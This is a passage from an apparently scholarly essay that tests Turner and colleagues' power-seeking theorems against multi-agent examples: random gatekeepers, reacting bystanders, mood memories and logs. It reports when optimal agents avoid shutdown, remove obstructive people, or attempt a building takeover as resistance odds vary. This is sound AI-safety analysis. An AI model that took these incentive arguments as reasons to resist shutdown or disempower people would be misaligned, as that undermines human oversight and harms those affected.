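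In that paper's setting, the learner must choose its algorithm before it knows the opponent's payoffs, so the same menu is available for every goal. The pairing argument behind the power-seeking theorems should carry over to menus, since it requires only that there be a set of possible futures and that values be weighted sums of rewards.

An optimal strategy against a learner can be very hard to find, even when one exists. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for playing against a multiplicative-weights learner falls short of the optimal payoff in some games, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The theorems' assumption that the agent is optimal is therefore much more demanding when the environment contains learners.

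## Other players as a source of chance

A player who has no memory and doesn't learn can still be a problem for the theorems if they act at random. The rules of the gate example are deterministic, but a gatekeeper who opens the named door with probability p and the other door otherwise makes the induced MDP's transitions random.

The published theorems allow other players to be treated as a source of chance, but Turner and colleagues note that "irregular stochasticity in environmental dynamics can make it hard to satisfy" the copy condition in Theorem 6.13. They leave sets that are "almost similar" to future work.

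### How a lottery destroys the copy

Let p be between 1/2 and 1. (Below 1/2, the agent can simply name the door it doesn't want.) A patient agent then has three possible long-run distributions:

| Plan | L | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right, naming R1 | 0 | p | 1 − p |
| right, naming R2 | 0 | 1 − p | p |

A swap changes which state each number belongs to, but not the numbers themselves. The left plan has a single 1, which no relabelling can turn into p and 1 − p unless p is 1. The left set doesn't contain a copy of the right set either, so Theorem 6.13 implies nothing about this choice. Corollary 6.14 doesn't help, because it requires at least two states that the agent can be sure of reaching and staying in forever, and L is now the only one.

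In *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Ofer objects that informal summaries of the theorems mention only which action leaves more options open, and so hide the need for a copy. Ofer's example is a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. Walking straight into a ghost guarantees one particular final board. If the player survives for now, the final board depends on the ghost's random moves, so no policy can guarantee any particular one. Corollary 6.14 applies to the original game only because its ghosts move predictably whenever they can kill.

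### The average tendency and the guarantee

Losing the copy doesn't mean losing the tendency. Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The agent names whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so going right earns p times the larger reward plus 1 − p times the smaller. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, and the smaller is 1/3. Since R(L) is uniform, its chance of being below any number between 0 and 1 equals that number. Therefore

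P(right is optimal) = p · 2/3 + (1 − p) · 1/3 = (1 + p)/3

This probability is 2/3 when the gatekeeper always opens the named door and about 57% when p is 0.7. It falls to 1/2 when p is 1/2, since which door the agent names then makes no difference.

When the theorems apply, they give a stronger guarantee, that going right wins or ties the vote in every orbit. In the gate example, this guarantee fails for every p below 1. Consider an agent that wants to avoid one state and is indifferent between the rest, so that one state has reward 0 and the other four have reward 1. This orbit has five members. If the 0 is on L, going right is better. If it is on R1 or R2, going left is better, because L always gives reward 1 while the gate might lead to the state with reward 0. If it is on the start or the gate, both directions are equally good. Left wins the vote by two to one. If p were 1, the agent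 could always avoid the door to the state with reward 0, and both votes for left would become ties.

Most reward assignments can also favour going left when all five rewards are different. Let p be 0.7 and let the rewards be 0, 0.8, 0.96, 0.992 and 0.9984, so that each falls short of 1 by a fifth as much as the one before. Going right carries a 30% chance of ending up in the worse of R1 and R2. If L's reward is between those of R1 and R2, the worse state's shortfall is at least five times L's, and 30% of that shortfall is already more than L's. The agent therefore goes left whenever L has the highest or the middle reward of the three, which happens in 80 of the 120 assignments. This reverses the baseline of 80 to 40 in favour of going right. If L is shutdown, the agent prefers certain shutdown to the lottery at the gate in two-thirds of these assignments.

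The result depends on how the rewards are spaced. If they are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and p is still 0.7, going right is optimal in 76 assignments and going left in 44.

For any single list of distinct rewards, a near-copy gives nearly the same guarantee once p is close enough to 1. With the list that favoured left at p = 0.7, right regains all 80 of its assignments when p exceeds about 0.994. But no value of p below 1 is high enough for every list, because lists whose best rewards are even closer together need a higher p.

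The formula (1 + p)/3 also depends on the rewards being uniform. Suppose each state independently has reward 1 with probability 0.9 and reward 0 otherwise. When p is 0.7, going left is strictly better 17.1% of the time, going right is strictly better 9.9% of the time, and the two tie otherwise. This reversal couldn't happen if Theorem 6.13 applied, because a distribution that draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution is the only member of its orbit.

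The comparison of POWER is more robust. At the gate, the agent's expected long-run reward equals the average of R(R1) and R(R2), plus (p − 1/2) times the gap between them. Averaged over every assignment of a list of distinct rewards, the first term equals the average reward of L, and the second is positive whenever p is above 1/2, so the gate still has more POWER than L. For the list that favours left, the gate has POWER 0.838 and L has 0.750 when p is 0.7. Going left is better in more of this list's assignments, but never by more than 0.44. Going right is better in 40 assignments, and in 24 of them by more than 0.9.

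Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the results to agents that aren't optimal, but they still rely on permutations. They consider any decision rule that takes an input, such as a reward function, and selects one of two sets of outcomes, A or B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every input that leads to A into one that leads to B. If n permutations have this property, and different permutations never produce the same input, then in every orbit at least n times as many inputs lead to B as to A.

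Turner and colleagues had left open whether more exchanges mean stronger incentives, and this result answers that question. The original gate example has two exchanges, so n = 2. But the result doesn't help with the lottery. With the list that favours left, 80 assignments lead left and only 40 lead right, so no permutation can match every left assignment to a different right one.

### When chance does no harm

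Theorem 6.13 still applies if chance is the same on both sides of the choice. Suppose going left now leads to a lottery in which the agent ends up permanently in L1 with probability p or in L2 with probability 1 − p, and cannot influence which. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns this into the lottery the agent gets by going right and naming R1. Going right therefore again offers a copy of what going left offers, and the agent can also name R2, so the theorem's conditions are met.

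Only the rewards of the four end states matter to a patient agent, and those rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. If p is 0.7 and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, going right is optimal in 14 arrangements and going left in 10. If the rewards are 0, 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, the split is 12 to 12, the weakest result the theorem allows. The theorem doesn't guarantee a two-to-one majority, even though swapping L1 with R2 and L2 with R1 also produces a copy. Turner and Tadepalli's condition requires that the two exchanges never turn different arrangements that favour left into the same arrangement, and here they sometimes do.

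The probabilities on the two sides don't always have to match exactly. Suppose the left lottery leads to L1 with probability 0.6 and L2 with probability 0.4, while the gatekeeper opens the named door with probability 0.7. No swap makes these probabilities match, so the theorem's stated condition fails. But the agent could reproduce the left lottery on the right by naming R1 three-quarters of the time and R2 otherwise, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A mixture of two plans is never worth more than the better of the two, so the inequalities in the proof still hold, and going right still wins or ties the vote in every orbit.

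The opposite mismatch does break the guarantee. If the left lottery is 0.7 to 0.3 and the gatekeeper opens the named door with probability 0.6, the agent can't reproduce the left lottery by going right. With rewards of 0, 0.64, 0.66 and 1, going left is then optimal in 14 of the 24 arrangements. The original lottery is the extreme case of this mismatch, because no mixture of uncertain outcomes can reproduce the certainty of staying in L.

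A bystander who moves at random and ignores the agent adds chance to every state without affecting the agent's options. Suppose the gatekeeper again always opens the named door, and a bystander outside picks one of two benches at random at each step. The state now includes both the agent's position and the bystander's, so L, R1 and R2 each become two joint states, one for each bench. None of these joint states is permanent, because the bystander keeps moving after the agent has stopped. Corollary 6.14 therefore no longer applies, even though the agent is as free to choose its own end state as before.

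Theorem 6.13 still applies. After going left, the agent is always at L, and after going right and naming R1, it is always at R1. In both cases the bystander spends half the time on each bench. Swapping L with R1 separately for each bench turns the first distribution into the second, and R2 remains as an extra option. Swapping L with R2 also works. The two swaps never produce the same arrangement, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, going right keeps at least a two-to-one majority in every orbit. The swaps would still work if the bystander preferred one bench or wandered around a whole city, but they would fail if the bystander reacted differently to the agent at L than at R1 or R2.

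The modeller must also keep recording the bystander's state after the agent reaches L. Suppose L is shutdown, represented as a single final state that leaves the bystander out. Going left then leads to one permanent state, while going right still leads to an even split between two. This destroys the copy, as the lottery did. The states that matter to a patient agent are now shutdown and the four joint states on the right. If these five states have rewards 0, 0.8, 0.96, 0.992 and 0.9984 in some order, shutdown is optimal in 64 of the 120 possible assignments.

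## When other players treat the agent differently in different positions

Theorem 6.13 still held in the example of the bystander who wandered between two benches because the agent's position didn't affect where the bystander sat. Most people do react to where the agent is, and fixing their policies doesn't prevent this, since a fixed policy can prescribe different behaviour in different states. The induced MDP includes these reactions, and its transition rule still doesn't depend on the date or the agent's goal. But the reactions can break the symmetry between the two sides of a choice.

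### A bystander who reacts to shutdown

Let L stand for shutdown again, and suppose the gatekeeper always opens the named door. While the agent is running, the bystander spends half the time on each bench. Once the agent has shut down, the bystander spends 90% of the time on bench 1. A patient agent has three possible long-run distributions over the joint states:

| Plan | L, bench 1 | L, bench 2 | R1, bench 1 | R1, bench 2 | R2, bench 1 | R2, bench 2 |
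|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, naming R1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| right, naming R2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No swap of states turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5 and 0.5, so neither side contains a copy of the other and Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply. Corollary 6.14 still doesn't apply, because no joint state is permanent. Shutdown is as final as before, and the agent is just as free to choose between R1 and R2, but the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown no longer works.

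The tendency to avoid shutdown is only slightly weaker when the bystander responds to the agent's position. If the rewards of the six joint states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, going right is optimal with probability 63%, compared with 67% when the bystander ignores the agent. But for some lists of rewards, going left to shutdown is now optimal in more than half of the possible arrangements. For example, the rewards 0, 0, 0.47, 0.82, 0.97 and 1 can be arranged in 360 ways, and going left is optimal in 184 of them. If the agent settles in R1 and one of its joint states there has zero reward, the agent spends half its time in that state, whichever bench the bystander is on. After shutdown, a zero-reward state with the bystander on bench 2 takes up only a tenth of the time.

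In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds a general bias of this kind. A rational superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires is biased, among other things, towards choices that leave less to chance. The bystander example shows how this can happen. An even mixture of two states averages their rewards, so its value tends to be middling. The value of a 90/10 mixture stays close to the reward of one state, so it is more often very high or very low. Of three plans, the one whose value varies most is the best more than a third of the time, and also the worst more than a third of the time. By becoming more predictable after shutdown, the bystander raises the probability that shutdown is optimal from 33% to 37%.

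### Reversing the gate example

Other players' reactions can also create a copy on the opposite side. Suppose going left now leads to a hallway where the agent chooses between two permanent end states, L1 and L2. Going right still leads to the gate, but the gatekeeper admits everyone to R1, whichever door they name.

The agent now has two possible futures on the left and one on the right. Swapping the gate with the hallway, and R1 with L1, turns the plan on the right into one of the plans on the left. Both routes take two steps, so Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate, and going left is optimal for most reward functions. If the rewards are all different, a patient agent goes left in two-thirds of the ways to assign them. For a patient agent with uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 2/3 at the hallway and 1/2 at the gate.

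Someone who had only the floor plan might predict the opposite, especially if there were more rooms behind the gate. Suppose there are ten. With a gatekeeper who opens whichever door the agent names, a patient agent goes right in five-sixths of the assignments. With a gatekeeper who admits everyone only to R1, it goes left in two-thirds of them. The building and the agent are the same in both cases. The theorems hold in both cases too, with opposite conclusions, because the sets of futures they compare already include the gatekeeper's response. (Thorstad gets a similar reversal without a second player, by replacing shutdown with a large network of states.)

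Other players' reactions matter for the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Money and territory give an agent more options if everyone else carries on as before. But if taking them leads other people to restrict what the agent can do, the agent can end up with fewer options than it started with, in which case taking them doesn't seek POWER. Gallow mentions in passing that having a larger menu than others "could engender resentment and competition which damages your relationships", and treats this damage as something a rational agent might prefer to avoid. In an induced MDP, the damage can also include lost options.

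### Retargetability as a weaker condition

Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability, which gave the two-to-one majorities in the original gate example, requires only n permutations, not a copy. Each permutation must turn every input leading to outcomes in A into one leading to outcomes in B, and no two may ever produce the same input. The inputs can be limited to a chosen set, such as the goals an agent might plausibly have, as long as the permutations never lead outside it. B then does at least as well as A for at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit, counting ties.

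Turner and Tadepalli apply this to a small environment from the original paper. From its starting state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a left room with one state where it can stay forever, or enter a right room with two such states. The original theorems imply that avoiding shutdown is optimal for a patient agent in at least half of every orbit. Exchanging the shutdown state with each of the three other resting states gives n = 3, which raises the bound to three-quarters. They suggest that in Pac-Man, which has far more places to end up, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

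These bounds count the states where the agent can be sure of staying, and other players can reduce that number. Suppose a second robot in the room on the right sometimes pushes the agent from either resting state there into the other. The agent can no longer be sure of staying in either, so only the resting state on the left still counts, and the bound falls from three-quarters to a half. If another robot sometimes pushes the agent out of that state too, the agent can be sure of staying only in shutdown, and there is no bound.

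Retargetability could still hold where these counts fail, because its definition doesn't mention resting states or optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it also covers agents that choose the worst option, and agents that pick at random from every option above some threshold. (For these results, B must contain n copies of A, and the exchanges must leave the full set of options unchanged.) The definition doesn't require the decision rule to belong to a single agent either. One can treat the agent and the other players together as one rule, whose input is the agent's goal and whose output is where play ends. For a patient agent, the versions of the gate example then compare as follows:

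| The other player | Is the whole system retargetable? |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper who opens the named door | from left to right, with n = 2 |
| Gatekeeper who admits everyone only to R1 (two end states on the left) | from right to left, with n = 2 |
| Bystander who reacts to shutdown | not from left to right if all goals count |
| Gatekeeper who sends everyone to L | never away from L |

With the reacting bystander, the system is not retargetable over all rewards. Of the arrangements of the reward list that favours shutdown, 184 lead left and only 176 lead right, so no permutation can match every arrangement that leads left with a different one that leads right. But the definition allows a smaller set of inputs. Suppose the only goals considered give a reward of 1 to one of the six joint states and 0 to the others. Two of these goals favour going left. Moving the reward from L to R1 or R2,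 while keeping the same bench, turns each of them into two goals that favour going right. For these goals, the system is retargetable with n = 2 even though there is no copy.

The gatekeeper who sends everyone to L makes the system behave like Turner and Tadepalli's example of a rule that isn't retargetable, a "stubborn" chooser that picks A whatever its input. The agent itself isn't stubborn, since it would try to go elsewhere if its goal changed. In their example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's own limitations have this effect. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets the key it needs to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for the game's items can't make it leave. They speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable because they explore more of what is possible. This seems plausible for limits within the agent,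 but limits that other people impose could tighten as the agent improves, if those people guard capable agents more closely.

So a system of agents can be retargetable, but checking whether it is may be as hard as answering the original question. Checking the copy condition requires only a description of the environment, including the other players' policies, while checking retargetability requires knowing where the whole system ends up for each goal, or at least enough about this to match the goals in pairs.

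### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a condition that is also weaker than requiring a copy but needs only a description of the environment. Tarsney models a choice as a finite decision tree and represents each position in the tree by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can bring about from there, including by randomising between plans. One position gives at least as much power as another if some relabelling of the outcomes turns every lottery available from the second into one available from the first.

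Allowing the agent to randomise makes this less demanding than requiring a copy. It also covers the earlier case in which the agent reproduced a 60/40 lottery by varying its requests to a gatekeeper who was 70% reliable. Tarsney proves that a randomly generated agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power in this sense as the one with less. "Randomly generated" mainly means that two agents are equally likely if they have the same utilities assigned to the outcomes in a different order.

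The condition doesn't help with the reacting bystander. Mixing the two plans on the right spreads the agent's time over four joint states, which takes it even further from 90/10. Going left and going right are therefore unranked. Tarsney proves that any ranking of this kind must leave some pairs of positions unranked if it is to predict the choices of every kind of randomly generated agent. The proof compares two positions that suit different goals. In terms of gatekeepers, suppose there are four rooms:

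- One gatekeeper lets the agent rule out a room, then picks evenly among the other three.
- Another lets the agent name a favourite, and gives that room a chance of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

An agent that dislikes one room (0 for that room, 1 for the others) expects 1 from the gatekeeper who lets it rule out a room and 5/6 from the other gatekeeper. An agent that likes only one room (1 for that room, 0 for the others) expects 1/3 from the first gatekeeper and 1/2 from the second. Which gatekeeper gives the agent more power depends on which kind of goal it is likely to have, and we can't determine that by counting rearrangements.

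### Whether removing people removes options

If most goals favour keeping options open, they might also favour removing people who could close those options. Gallow objects that removing people can also remove options, since fewer others remain to interact with. According to Thorstad, Gallow also replies that a bias towards preserving options isn't a bias towards making them as likely as possible to remain.

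A variant of the gate example can test whether removing people removes options. Suppose a patient agent will settle in R1 or R2, and can first remove a person from the building for good. The state records whether the person is still there. The effect of removal on the agent's options depends on what the person would otherwise have done:

| What the person does if allowed to stay | Futures if the person stays | Futures after removal | Which is optimal more often |
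|---|---|---|---|
| Sits permanently on whichever bench the agent suggests | 4 | 2 | letting the person stay, by at least two to one |
| Moves between the benches at random | 2, both uncertain | 2, both certain | removal, with probability 59% for uniform rewards |
| Opens R1 or R2 on request, when nobody else can | 2 | 1 (stuck at the gate) | letting the person stay, by at least two to one |
| Keeps R2 locked, when it would otherwise be open | 1 | 2 | removal, by at least two to one |

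Gallow is right that removing people can remove options, but it can also add them. The second row shows that removal can be the more common choice even when it adds no options. A person who moves at random makes the agent's future less certain without giving the agent more control, so the bias towards leaving less to chance favours removal.

Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but argues that this differs from a bias towards acquiring power in any ordinary sense. The third row of the table supports this distinction, because the agent there keeps its options open by leaving the gatekeeper in control of the doors. An agent that wants to keep its options open therefore has reason to preserve people who respond to its requests and to get rid of those who obstruct it. We can infer little from this about how it would treat humanity as a whole, which includes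 both kinds of people.

Gallow's method takes other people's reactions as given. To set up a decision, Gallow specifies which actions are available and what each would accomplish, so anything other people would do in response must be part of that description. Gallow knows of a natural way to assign probabilities to an agent's possible desires, but knows of none for the decisions it might face. Results that depend on the decision therefore need assumptions about which decisions are likely. When people are involved, many of those assumptions will be about how they react.

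### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of getting absolute power, or something close to it. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A position with absolute power includes every lottery available anywhere else, so the problem of unranked positions disappears. In a world where many agents hold power and none can hope to control everything, seeking power is risky and may rule out things the agent wants, such as a quiet life, so convergence may be of little use in predicting what agents will do.

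Even when absolute power is possible, other people may resist an attempt to take it. Tarsney says it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is costly. A small example gives an idea of what such a calculation looks like. Suppose there are five permanent end states, L and R1 to R4. The agent can settle quietly in R1 or R2, or it can try to take over the building. If it succeeds, it can settle in any of the five. With probability p, other people stop it and shut it down permanently in L. The rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any of 120 arrangements:

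| Chance that others stop the agent (p) | Takeover attempt is optimal | Settling quietly is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 56 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 80 |

In 24 of the arrangements, L has the highest reward. The agent then attempts a takeover whatever the value of p, because it will end up in L whether it succeeds or fails. Among the rest, attempts become less common as p rises. The exact numbers depend on how the rewards are spaced, but they fit Tarsney's view that convergence is more informative when absolute power is easier to get. The prize is the same in every row, so a change in how reliably people resist is enough to determine whether the agent attempts a takeover in most of the arrangements or in only a minority.

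Whether a position gives absolute power can depend on other people's dispositions. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that they would accept any other suggestion. Given how the others would respond, each friend has absolute power over the toppings. They can all have it at once because each has it only on the assumption that the others won't insist on something else. Both players in matching pennies can have a POWER of 1 for the same reason.

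The friends' willingness to defer plays the same role as the fixed policies in an induced MDP. When agents want different things and won't defer, Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous, since one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. An agent seeking power would then also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. Tarsney calls for a formal investigation of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal, which he leaves open.

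## Which goals are counted once the state is enlarged

Turner and colleagues count reward functions that can assign a different reward to every state, so when another player's memory becomes part of the state, the count also includes goals about that memory. For example, an agent might prefer R1 with a contented gatekeeper to R1 with a resentful one. Every such preference is another way for a goal to favour going right.

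### A gatekeeper with moods

Suppose the gatekeeper always opens the named door, and the way the agent asks leaves the gatekeeper permanently pleased, neutral or offended. If the agent goes left, it never meets the gatekeeper, who stays neutral. A patient agent can end up in seven states: L, or either R1 or R2 with any of the three moods. If the rewards for these states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 6/7. With k moods, the probability is 2k/(2k + 1).

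If goals don't depend on moods, only the rewards of L, R1 and R2 matter, and the probability stays at 2/3. The building, the gatekeeper and the agent's available actions are the same in both cases.

Other goals fall in between. Suppose the agent's reward is one number for the place plus another for the mood, with each number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Going right is then optimal with probability 73/90, or about 81%.

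Moods don't always favour going right. The table gives the probability that going right is optimal in four versions of the example, each with three moods:

| Where the agent can choose the mood | Goals about places only | Goals about places and moods |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the right | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| On both sides | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Only on the left, by leaving a parting message | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Only on the right, where the gatekeeper admits everyone to R1, while the left offers L1 and L2 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

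In the last two rows, counting goals about moods reverses the majority. If L is shutdown, shutdown is the best option for 60% of goals, because the agent can use its parting message to choose how the gatekeeper will remember it.

### Swaps that keep place and memory apart

The pairing proof of the power-seeking theorems still works when only some goals count, as long as both goals in each pair are among them.

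A goal that ignores moods might give a reward of 5 to L, 4 to R1 and 2 to R2. Swapping L with "R1, gatekeeper pleased" produces a goal that favours right. But the new goal gives R1 5 when the gatekeeper is pleased and 4 otherwise, so it doesn't ignore moods. The same problem affects all six swaps behind the 6/7.

Turner and Tadepalli require that permutations never take an allowed goal outside the set of allowed goals, so their bounds cover only the part of each orbit inside that set.

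For goals that ignore memory, a swap is safe if any two enlarged states with the same original state s, whatever their memory m, still share an original state after the swap. In the mood example, one such swap exchanges each version of L with the version of R1 that has the same mood. This requires three versions of L, although the agent can reach only the neutral one. The goal above then becomes one that gives 5 to R1 and 4 to L, whatever the mood. Exchanging L with R2 also works, and together the two swaps give the two-to-one majority.

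It is often easier to remove the memory from the visit distributions. If R(s, m) = r(s), the value of a policy is

V = Σₛ [ Σₘ f(s, m) ] · r(s)

where f(s, m) is the discounted number of visits to the enlarged state. The inner sum gives a shorter list with one number per original state. The proof works on these shorter lists, using swaps of original states, even if some places have more possible memories than others. The memory still affects which lists the agent can produce, but it no longer adds goals.

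This distinction changes the result for the gatekeeper who opens a door only when the agent names it twice in a row. When the gate has one reward, going left is optimal in a quarter of the assignments. If goals can distinguish "R1 named last" from "R2 named last", an agent that stays at the gate must alternate between the doors, so it earns the average of two rewards. That average is less likely than a single reward to be the highest available. When rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the probability that going left is optimal rises to 13/48, or about 27%.

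Turner and colleagues expect many environments to have states that factor into separate parts, such as a room number and a position within the room. Changing only the room number then turns one set of long-run futures into another. Place and the other player's memory can be two such parts, but only if that memory works similarly in each place.

A similar restriction on goals appears in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). One of its theorems assumes that the rewards of different observations are independent. A later version divides the observations into cells. All observations in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The result then depends on the highest probability with which the agent can reach a cell, rather than a particular observation inside it. In the mood example, each place would be a cell. The paper presents the division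 as an approximation that rewards are unlikely ever to fit exactly.

### The unread blog

Ofer, the commenter who objected to informal summaries of the theorems, argues that the choice of what to include in the state can remove the tendency to seek power altogether. For example, a student might write about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The possible futures then form a tree that branches equally at every point, and if rewards are independent, all states have the same POWER.

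This is exactly true of an infinite tree. In a finite tree whose last states are permanent, only states at the same depth have equal POWER, but that is enough for the objection, because an agent choosing between branches compares states at the same depth.

In the gate example, suppose the agent has two buttons, which mean left and right at the start and R1 and R2 at the gate. Elsewhere the buttons do nothing, but a log permanently records the first four presses. Eight of the 16 possible logs begin with left and eight with right. If every combination of place and log has its own independent reward, going right is optimal with probability 1/2.

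Ofer and Turner disagreed about whether a real environment would contain such a log. Turner said that the log keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, whereas security camera footage would no longer depend on those choices. Ofer replied that the agent might survive in a small box with no influence outside it, which would be much like being dead, while the state still recorded what it did there. In a deterministic world with reversible physics, a complete description of the present is generally enough to work out the past, even without a log.

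In the gate example, if L is a small box with working buttons, the probability that right is optimal is 1/2. If L is real shutdown and nobody presses anything there, left leads to only one final state while right still leads to eight, so the probability is 8/9.

The objection applies to states that record the whole history of play, because they include a permanent log of the agent's own actions. But a memory of the last K steps loses old entries, so if the buttons work everywhere, the agent can eventually produce the same patterns of recent presses at L, R1 and R2. Each place then offers an equivalent set of futures, and the probability returns to 2/3.

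A history also records what the other players did, including actions that made no difference. Suppose the log holds only the agent's first two presses, so that each side has two possible logs. Suppose also that the gatekeeper says "good morning" or "good evening" at random, and the history records which. Going right then leads to an even lottery between two histories, whichever door the agent names, while going left still leads to a history the agent can choose with certainty. With uniform rewards, left is optimal with probability 71/120, or about 59%, so adding the greeting reverses the original majority.

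### What fixes the state

Turner replies to the blog that the modeller isn't free to choose the MDP. The agent's designers decide how to encode what it observes and what it can do. These encodings and the way the task works together determine the states, actions and transition rule.

In Turner's Pac-Man example, someone might claim that being caught by the red ghost is 5 googolplex different final states that only look alike. Turner treats this as a checkable claim about the encoding, and a false one. If it were true, reward functions could distinguish those states, and most reward functions would make it optimal to be caught.

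adamShimi, who had also commented on the multi-agent version of POWER, objected that this moves the choice to the design of the agent. A very coarse encoding of Pac-Man might have only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then offer no more final states than death. Turner agreed that several designs are possible. To predict what future agents will do, one needs beliefs about which designs people will use and which goals are likely under each, as well as knowledge of the environment.

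Turner's reply settles the case of the unread blog if the agent's observations don't include it. It is less helpful for other players, whose memory is in the state because the transition rule has to include whatever their behaviour depends on, whether or not the agent's designers encoded it. Turner's argument assumes that the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and action. If a gatekeeper has a hidden grudge, that assumption is false, and the encoding gives a POMDP instead of an MDP.

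Even when the agent can see everything, the other player's behaviour doesn't determine how much of that player's memory to record. Suppose the agent makes ten statements at the gate, any of which may be a lie. The gatekeeper opens the named door regardless, but never again greets an agent that has lied. Recording whether the agent has ever lied is enough to predict this behaviour, and gives k = 2. A record of which statements were lies predicts the same behaviour but gives k = 1,024. If every enlarged state has an independent reward, the probability that right is optimal is 4/5 with the short record and 2048/2049 with the long one.

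The theorems use the same list of states for what the other players respond to and what the agent's goals can distinguish, although the first depends on the other players and the second on the agent. In the reply, Turner described where to look for the second in an existing agent, but an agent may observe far more than it cares about. Turner also noted, in the discussion with Ofer, that goals carried over from the original environment ignore the added log, so they still favour avoiding shutdown as often as before. The tendency disappears only when the count includes all goals over the enlarged states.

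### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the dependence on states to challenge the conclusion about shutdown. Turner and colleagues' small environment has two rooms and a shutdown state. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, though it can move between any two of them in one step. Each state in Dreamland stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available in either room, so Proposition 6.9 implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

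Thorstad considers two answers. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger isn't durable, since designers could deal with it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but thinks accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If replacing shutdown with a large network barely changes what agents do, then we can infer little about whether they will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

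Turner's remark about the red ghost amounts to the first answer, at least for an agent whose goals distinguish between the dream states. To rely on this, designers would need to know that the agent's goals vary as freely inside Dreamland as outside it, and extra states don't guarantee that.

The second answer still allows some counting. If goals give every dream state the same reward, we can treat Dreamland as a single place and count goals over places. Suppose L in the gate example becomes three dream states. Going right is optimal with probability 2/5 if their rewards are independent and 2/3 if they are always equal. Thorstad is right that we can't choose between these figures from the number of states alone. We need to know about the agent's likely goals, including whether they also treat R1 and R2 as much the same.

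Other people's memories can create a Dreamland without anyone designing one. In the mood example, the parting message at L created one by giving the agent three versions of shutdown to choose from. Few designers would expect an agent's goals to vary as much between those versions as between shutdown and continued operation.

### Goals about features

Turner later addressed the problem of unrealistic goals by considering rewards that depend on observable features, such as points for each dot Pac-Man eats. A goal is then a short list of weights, one per feature, and the argument works by rearranging these weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

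Narrowing the set of goals can strengthen the guarantee. In one small grid, the agent can rest on a triangle or an unmarked square on the left, and on a circle, a star or an unmarked square on the right. The theorem for arbitrary state rewards guarantees that going right does at least as well as going left in half of each orbit. If the reward depends only on the shapes, the guarantee rises to two-thirds, because the triangle's weight can be swapped with the circle's or the star's.

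Features can also remove the guarantee. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, and the agent can reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) on the left or (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the right. If both weights are negative, left is better even after the weights are swapped, although the two sides look symmetrical. Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry of states to carry over to features. Swapping states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those. The swaps that kept place and memory apart meet this condition when the features are places.

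Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, with a reward that gives a weight to each kind of item the player holds at the end. They consider a learning algorithm that can explore three rooms beyond the first. An agent that stays in the first room can get a key, and one that leaves can get a sword as well. They argue that if the agent stays, the key must have a larger weight than the sword, so exchanging the two weights would make it leave. But an agent that maximises this reward would leave even without the exchange, because it can finish with both items by leaving, and Turner and Tadepalli assume that all the weights are positive.

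Features can describe other players too. Suppose goals in the mood example depend only on whether the gatekeeper ends up pleased, neutral or offended. Going left leaves the gatekeeper neutral, which the agent can also achieve by going right. Going right is therefore strictly better in two-thirds of the ways to rank the three moods, and the two directions tie in the rest. If the only feature is whether the agent is still running, going right is better in half the rankings and shutting down in the other half.

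## When other players respond to the agent's goal or policy

Counting goals is informative only if the environment is the same for every goal. The people who deal with an agent often know something about its goal, because they designed it or have read its instructions. If they act on that knowledge, changing the agent's goal also changes its environment.

### A gatekeeper who knows the goal

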